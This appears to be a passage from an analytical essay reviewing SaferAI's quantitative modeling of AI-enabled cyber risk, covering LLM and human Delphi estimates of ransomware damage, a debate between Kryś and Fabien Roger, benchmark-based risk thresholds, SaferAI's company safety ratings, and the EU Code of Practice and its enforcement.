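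Discussion in a Delphi study is supposed to let people correct each other's mistakes, but here it made the problem worse. In the Opus panel, only one role read the question the way the human experts did, and it estimated $575,000 for the easiest task. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the other roles' much lower, mistaken answers.

This closed a gap in the new panels only. SaferAI's estimators put the ransom near $627,000, so they seem to have started from $550,000 as well, and the misreading cannot explain why their totals were so low. Nor could Lorenz and Fritz explain the disagreement about how many attacks AI would cause. For an AI that solves the hardest task, the final median estimates were:

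| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | about 158,000 |

The last column multiplies the medians and is only a rough guide, but the Opus panel's figure is 19 times the GPT panel's. Both panels listed the same obstacles, such as police pressure and the limited capacity of ransomware operations, but disagreed about how many attackers would overcome them. Their written reasons do not explain the difference.

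This matters for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. SaferAI found its LLM estimators cautious, but the Opus panel's estimates were far above the human experts', so one cannot assume that language models err on the low side. SaferAI's five estimators were also a single model in five roles, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after it, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after.

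Language models make it cheap to repeat a study. SaferAI's human study of one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, while Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on the frontier-model runs they report. Running several models on each scenario would at least show where the estimates depend on the model.

### The exchange with Fabien Roger

In 2026 Kryś defended the method on LessWrong against Fabien Roger, a researcher in empirical AI safety. Roger had co-authored SaferAI's 2025 framework for managing the risks of advanced AI.

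Roger asked why SaferAI multiplies many narrow estimates instead of telling cybersecurity experts what an AI can do and asking them for the likely annual damage. Roger guessed that the direct question would give more accurate totals, and experts could still explain their reasoning. A pilot survey in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organization GovAI, took a similar approach by asking respondents for total annual damages.

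Kryś replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Roger thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to use narrow questions, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and using a model chosen by the organizers hides that disagreement. Kryś answered that experts might disagree about a total only because they are picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions help separate this from real disagreement.

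The ransom question supports Kryś's point. It was misunderstood even though it was narrow, but Lorenz and Fritz could find and fix the mistake because the question was asked separately. The same mistake inside an estimate of total damage would be much harder to notice. Kryś conceded that it might be good for experts to bring their own interpretations, since averaging them could cover more possibilities. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI had not tested the idea.

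Neither Kryś nor Roger had direct evidence on whether breaking a question down makes the estimates more accurate. Kryś pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a textbook on eliciting probabilities, which found that it does. He noted that they were old and might not apply to this kind of modeling. He was also unsure whether multiplying the answers loses the accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. Roger offered an intuition and admitted to not knowing the field well.

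Roger made a stronger point about what the models leave out. If attacks become more profitable, there will be more of them, and victims who lose too much will spend more on defense. Governments may also step in. In the baseline, each ransomware group collects about $2.1 million a year. If AI doubled the success rate, and therefore the income, new groups would join and some victims would fix their backups. An expert could allow for this when estimating the number of attackers, but would first have to guess how AI changes everything else, which is close to the question about total damage that the method tries to avoid.

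Kryś agreed that the models' biggest drawback for now was probably that they are static, though he was not confident that asking for totals would handle this better. He also acknowledged that the models treat the risk factors as independent. Sampling one expert at a time preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists, but within one expert's answers, a year with many attacks is no more likely than any other to have large payouts.

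The size of this error depends on how closely the factors move together. Suppose a year brings either 100 or 300 successful attacks, and each attack does either $0.5 million or $1.5 million of damage, with even odds for both. If the two are unrelated, expected damage is $200 million. If attacks are always costlier in years when there are more of them, it is $250 million. Statisticians can model such links with copulas, functions that describe how quantities vary together. Kryś objected that experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could do more harm than good.

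Roger also thought the comparison with nuclear power was weak, because the results of a reactor study depend much more on the model. Kryś was less sure that this criticism applied to cyber than to loss of control, because in cyber one can at least write down plausible routes to harm. In a separate comment, Roger expected safety decisions during very rapid AI progress to be more like wartime decisions, with adversaries and no safe option available, than like risk assessments of power plants.

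Kryś made the better case for breaking risk down when the aim is to decide what to do about it, because a total alone doesn't show a defender which step to harden or an evaluator which test to build. His case for trusting the totals is incomplete, and he did not claim otherwise. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and adjust the detailed models with the direct estimates, but it has lacked the time and money to pay enough experts. Combining the approaches would expose steps that make no sense together, but it would still compare one set of opinions with another.

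### An aging scale and no incident data

Kryś said that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach, and the problem is growing with time. The late-2025 level was out of date from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted, but the BountyBench result came from an agent that ran OpenAI's older o3 model and had three tries at each task. The public leaderboard had no newer results, and Murray and colleagues say that using the older one probably led them to underestimate the uplift from the best AI of the time.

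If a current AI model approaches the saturated level, the estimates for that level become claims about the real damage to expect if criminals can use that model freely. They are also the highest estimates the risk models can give. An AI that can barely complete every selected task would get the same damage figure as a much stronger successor, so the scale couldn't distinguish between new AI systems when their differences might matter most.

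A high score on Cybench alone would not reach the saturated level, which also covers BountyBench. Roger doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Kryś said that SaferAI was working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks, records of what AI agents do, and reports of real incidents.

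The models also hold defenses constant. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true when the target is a small clinic or utility. But a software owner can use the same AI as a criminal to find flaws. BountyBench also has tasks in which an AI repairs flaws, though the team used only the tasks in which it finds them. Results on the repair tasks would be a good starting point for modeling defenders.

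The models assume that defenses stay constant and that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, which probably makes the estimates too high. Old benchmark results and poor coverage of rare, very costly attacks probably make them too low. Nobody can tell which errors are larger without comparing the estimates with actual losses, and SaferAI said when it presented the models that it had not yet validated them against incident data. It has published the full baseline for one scenario, the LLM estimates for that scenario, and the code for running the LLM estimators. It promised to release all nine fully estimated models in the following months, which would let outsiders check the eight scenarios whose estimates rely on LLMs alone.

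## How the modeling connects to company ratings, risk thresholds and the EU Code

SaferAI wants damage estimates mainly so that companies and regulators can compare them with a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. Society first decides how much harm it will accept from AI. Risk modelers then work out which benchmark score would bring the risk up to that limit, and how good a company's safeguards must be once its model reaches that score. If the company can't build safeguards that good, it stops development until it can.

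### From a damage limit to a benchmark score

Campos and colleagues call the limit a risk tolerance, another name for a risk threshold. They would like it to state a severity and a yearly probability. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability for a described event, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit and companies should publish their own until then.

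The framework then pairs two measurements. One is the key risk indicator, such as a benchmark score. The other is a *key control indicator*, which measures how well safeguards work, for example by counting how often users get a model to ignore its restrictions each month. In an invented example, Campos and colleagues say that a model scoring 60% on Cybench might need "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft, to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. (They wrote "below $500M", which must be a slip.)

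The cyber models could supply the link between scores and damage. Suppose they gave the following curve for the damage that AI adds each year, again with invented numbers:

| Hardest of 40 tasks the AI can solve | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 5 | $2 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Task 10 | $4 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| Task 20 | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million |
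| Task 30 | $20 million | $110 million | $600 million |
| Task 40 | $45 million | $240 million | $1.4 billion |

If the limit is $50 million, a model could solve tasks up to task 20 without needing extra safeguards under the middle estimate, up to about task 6 under the high estimate, and all of them under the low estimate. Doubling the limit to $100 million would raise the middle estimate's cutoff only to about task 28. So the choice of estimate can matter more than the choice of limit, and choosing the estimate is a political decision about how cautious to be.

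A spread this wide is realistic, given how far apart the human and LLM estimates for small-company ransomware were. A cautious regulator would use the high estimate, but that might set the cutoff so low that almost every useful model exceeds it, and the threshold would no longer help tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

The table also shows how much the safeguards must prevent. On the middle estimate, a model that solves task 30 adds $110 million, so safeguards must prevent at least $60 million of that, or 55%. For a model that solves task 40, they must prevent 79%. On the high estimate, they must prevent 92% even for the task 30 model.

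SaferAI's cyber models don't cover this second half of the calculation. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so someone would still have to estimate how much damage a given safeguard prevents. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below a limit.

It is also unclear who the limit applies to. The curve estimates what happens when criminals have an AI of a certain ability, whoever made it. If five companies sell equally capable models, each could stay within its own $50 million limit while the total goes far over that amount. Safeguards on a paid service also achieve little if criminals can download an equally good model. A commenter on SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* similarly complained that rating the leading companies ignores the growing risk from open-source AI.

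SaferAI's best reply to these difficulties is that capability thresholds don't avoid them. The same post describes a conversation its staff had often had. One person says a company's safeguards are too weak because an attack could kill a million people. The other puts the chance at 5%, and they end up debating whether 5% is acceptable. A company that picks a capability threshold has implicitly decided what chance is acceptable, but outsiders have no number to dispute. This is a good argument for publishing the estimate and the limit, though it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate enough to set the cutoff.

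### Rating the companies

SaferAI also uses the framework to grade companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024. But the first ratings used a scale from 0 to 5, left out internal governance and drew on all of a company's public documents, so a lower score in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that a company got worse.

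Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, extended the ratings to 12 companies. They read only the companies' safety frameworks and scored each one on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Overall |
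|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 11% | 27% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 20% | 21% | 18% |

The first two dimensions contain the criteria closest to the cyber models. Under risk identification, companies earn points for publishing scenarios of how their AI could cause harm, estimating the probability and severity of each, and having outsiders check them. Under risk analysis, they earn points for stating a risk tolerance and for showing that their capability thresholds and safeguards keep risk below it. Anthropic's lead comes from the other two dimensions. If only the first two were averaged, OpenAI would come first with 30%, followed by Meta with 25% and Anthropic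 with about 24%.

Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) scored highest on risk modeling. Meta describes, for example, an AI that, without human help, breaks into a well-defended company network and steals its secrets or holds it to ransom. xAI lists five steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But no company published a probability or severity for any of its risk models.

Companies did even worse on risk tolerance, where Meta's 22% was the best score. xAI specifies a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither states what probability of such harm it would accept, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company is within its limit.

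One objection to the ratings is that SaferAI wrote the standard by which it grades companies. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers. They answer that the framework adapts established practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This answer is convincing for governance, since internal audits and a senior executive for risk are ordinary in other industries, and a company that adopted the best governance provisions found among the 12 companies would score 75%.

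The answer is weaker for risk analysis, where the same exercise yields only 28%. Other industries do set numerical limits on risk, but SaferAI devised the weights and the scheme for converting such limits into AI benchmark scores and safeguard targets. Companies lose points for not demonstrating something that, according to the framework, nobody can yet demonstrate rigorously. Stelling and colleagues do call the criteria aspirational. They also published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to any score it disputes.

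G42's third place deserves scrutiny because SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and the scores show no obvious favoritism, as G42 is close to the median in the two dimensions SaferAI cares about most. Still, an outside grader for G42 would have been better.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings measure what companies promise. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues report both facts, but the method still gives xAI one of the highest scores for risk modeling.

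The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers more than written policies, ranks companies differently. In it, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at certain danger thresholds. SaferAI's scores predate some of these changes. For example, they cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

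### What the EU Code requires

Companies can change a voluntary policy at any time, so SaferAI has an interest in regulation that requires risk modeling. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those that make the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which at the time meant those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

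The chapter appears in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code must develop scenarios, model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must send the results to the European Commission's AI Office before putting the AI model on the market.

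Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above the current model's level. They must explain why these tiers keep risk acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

For some risks, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It cannot do this for cyber offense, which is one of the four risks that every signatory must address.

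The EU Code requires less than SaferAI's framework does. Companies must define capability tiers, but they don't have to use estimates of harm to do so. The estimates can be words, such as a risk score of "moderate", and each company decides what counts as acceptable. In his August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) described the required estimates as orders of magnitude or intervals, for example a 1% to 10% chance that misuse kills more than 1,000 people. The Code allows such estimates but doesn't require them.

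The requirements for risk modeling could still become stricter if the meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes. Campos expects the AI Office to update the term as methods improve, and guessed that good research could become a requirement within eight to 12 months. If the office came to see quantitative models as the state of the art, companies would find it harder to submit a one-word estimate. SaferAI would benefit, since it develops such models and advises companies on risk management.

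### SaferAI's part in the Code and in standards

The documents show that SaferAI took part in the consultation on the Code, but not that it wrote any of the text. Nine independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, none of them from SaferAI. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Papadatos discloses giving feedback in a public process with more than 1,400 participants. Campos's statement that the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework compares the two without claiming that SaferAI helped write the Code.

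Under both texts, companies should identify risks, analyze them, compare them with a limit set in advance and add safeguards if necessary. But this sequence is standard in risk management, so the resemblance could easily come from common sources.

SaferAI has a clearer role in technical standards. James Gealy, who leads its standards work, is co-leading the European standard on AI risk management and editing an international one on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models, according to his AI Standards Hub page. The European standards concern AI systems in high-risk applications, while the Code concerns general-purpose models (Hallensleben, 2025).

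### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

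The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, but the law still applies to it, and it has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code's effect depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads what companies send. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfill about three quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. He also expected the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst, because reluctant companies would do the minimum and the EU alone would struggle to stop them.

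Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the modeling has improved. Companies give the AI Office their full reports but only have to publish summaries, and Campos doubted that these would include the risk estimates.

### Government contracts and outside views

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the UK government. In October 2025 its parent department gave SaferAI a £63,542.92 contract to review the institute's methods for assessing risk (Find Tender, *Justification*, 2025). The department invited no competing bids, on the grounds that for technical reasons only SaferAI could do the work.

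The CBRN project for the AI Office is more ambitious. It runs for three years and is also meant to produce risk thresholds, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The project gives SaferAI a direct way to get its models into a regulator's work. SaferAI also sat on the task force that informed the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, alongside OpenAI, Google and other companies that would do the reporting, as the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* page shows.

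These contracts are evidence that officials find the approach useful, but not that the cyber estimates are right, since neither contract was for checking them.

In explaining a grant to SaferAI on the funding platform Manifund, Adam Gleave called the organization a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards, but worried that its inexperienced leadership was taking on too many kinds of work. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which later chose SaferAI as a partner in the CBRN consortium, so the grant and the partnership are not independent endorsements.

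The Commission's own Joint Research Centre proposes a different way to decide when a model is too dangerous, which combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This is easier to apply than SaferAI's method because it doesn't require estimating how many criminals there are or how much they steal. But it also doesn't estimate how much harm to expect from a model that sets off both triggers.

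GovAI did estimate harm in its survey on AI-enabled computer worms, by asking respondents directly for total damages. The survey is a useful comparison for SaferAI's method because the two approaches can go wrong in different ways. But GovAI is also a subcontractor in the CBRN consortium, so future agreement between the two groups on CBRN risk would be weaker evidence.

Researchers at Oxford have taken up many of the same questions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which covers unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. Papadatos, Gealy and Murray are among its 29 authors, so it is not an independent assessment of SaferAI's work. Its lead author, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair for the EU Code. The field is small, and the same people often write the methods, advise on the rules and review the results.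 A test by people with no stake in the method would therefore be more useful than another endorsement from within the field.
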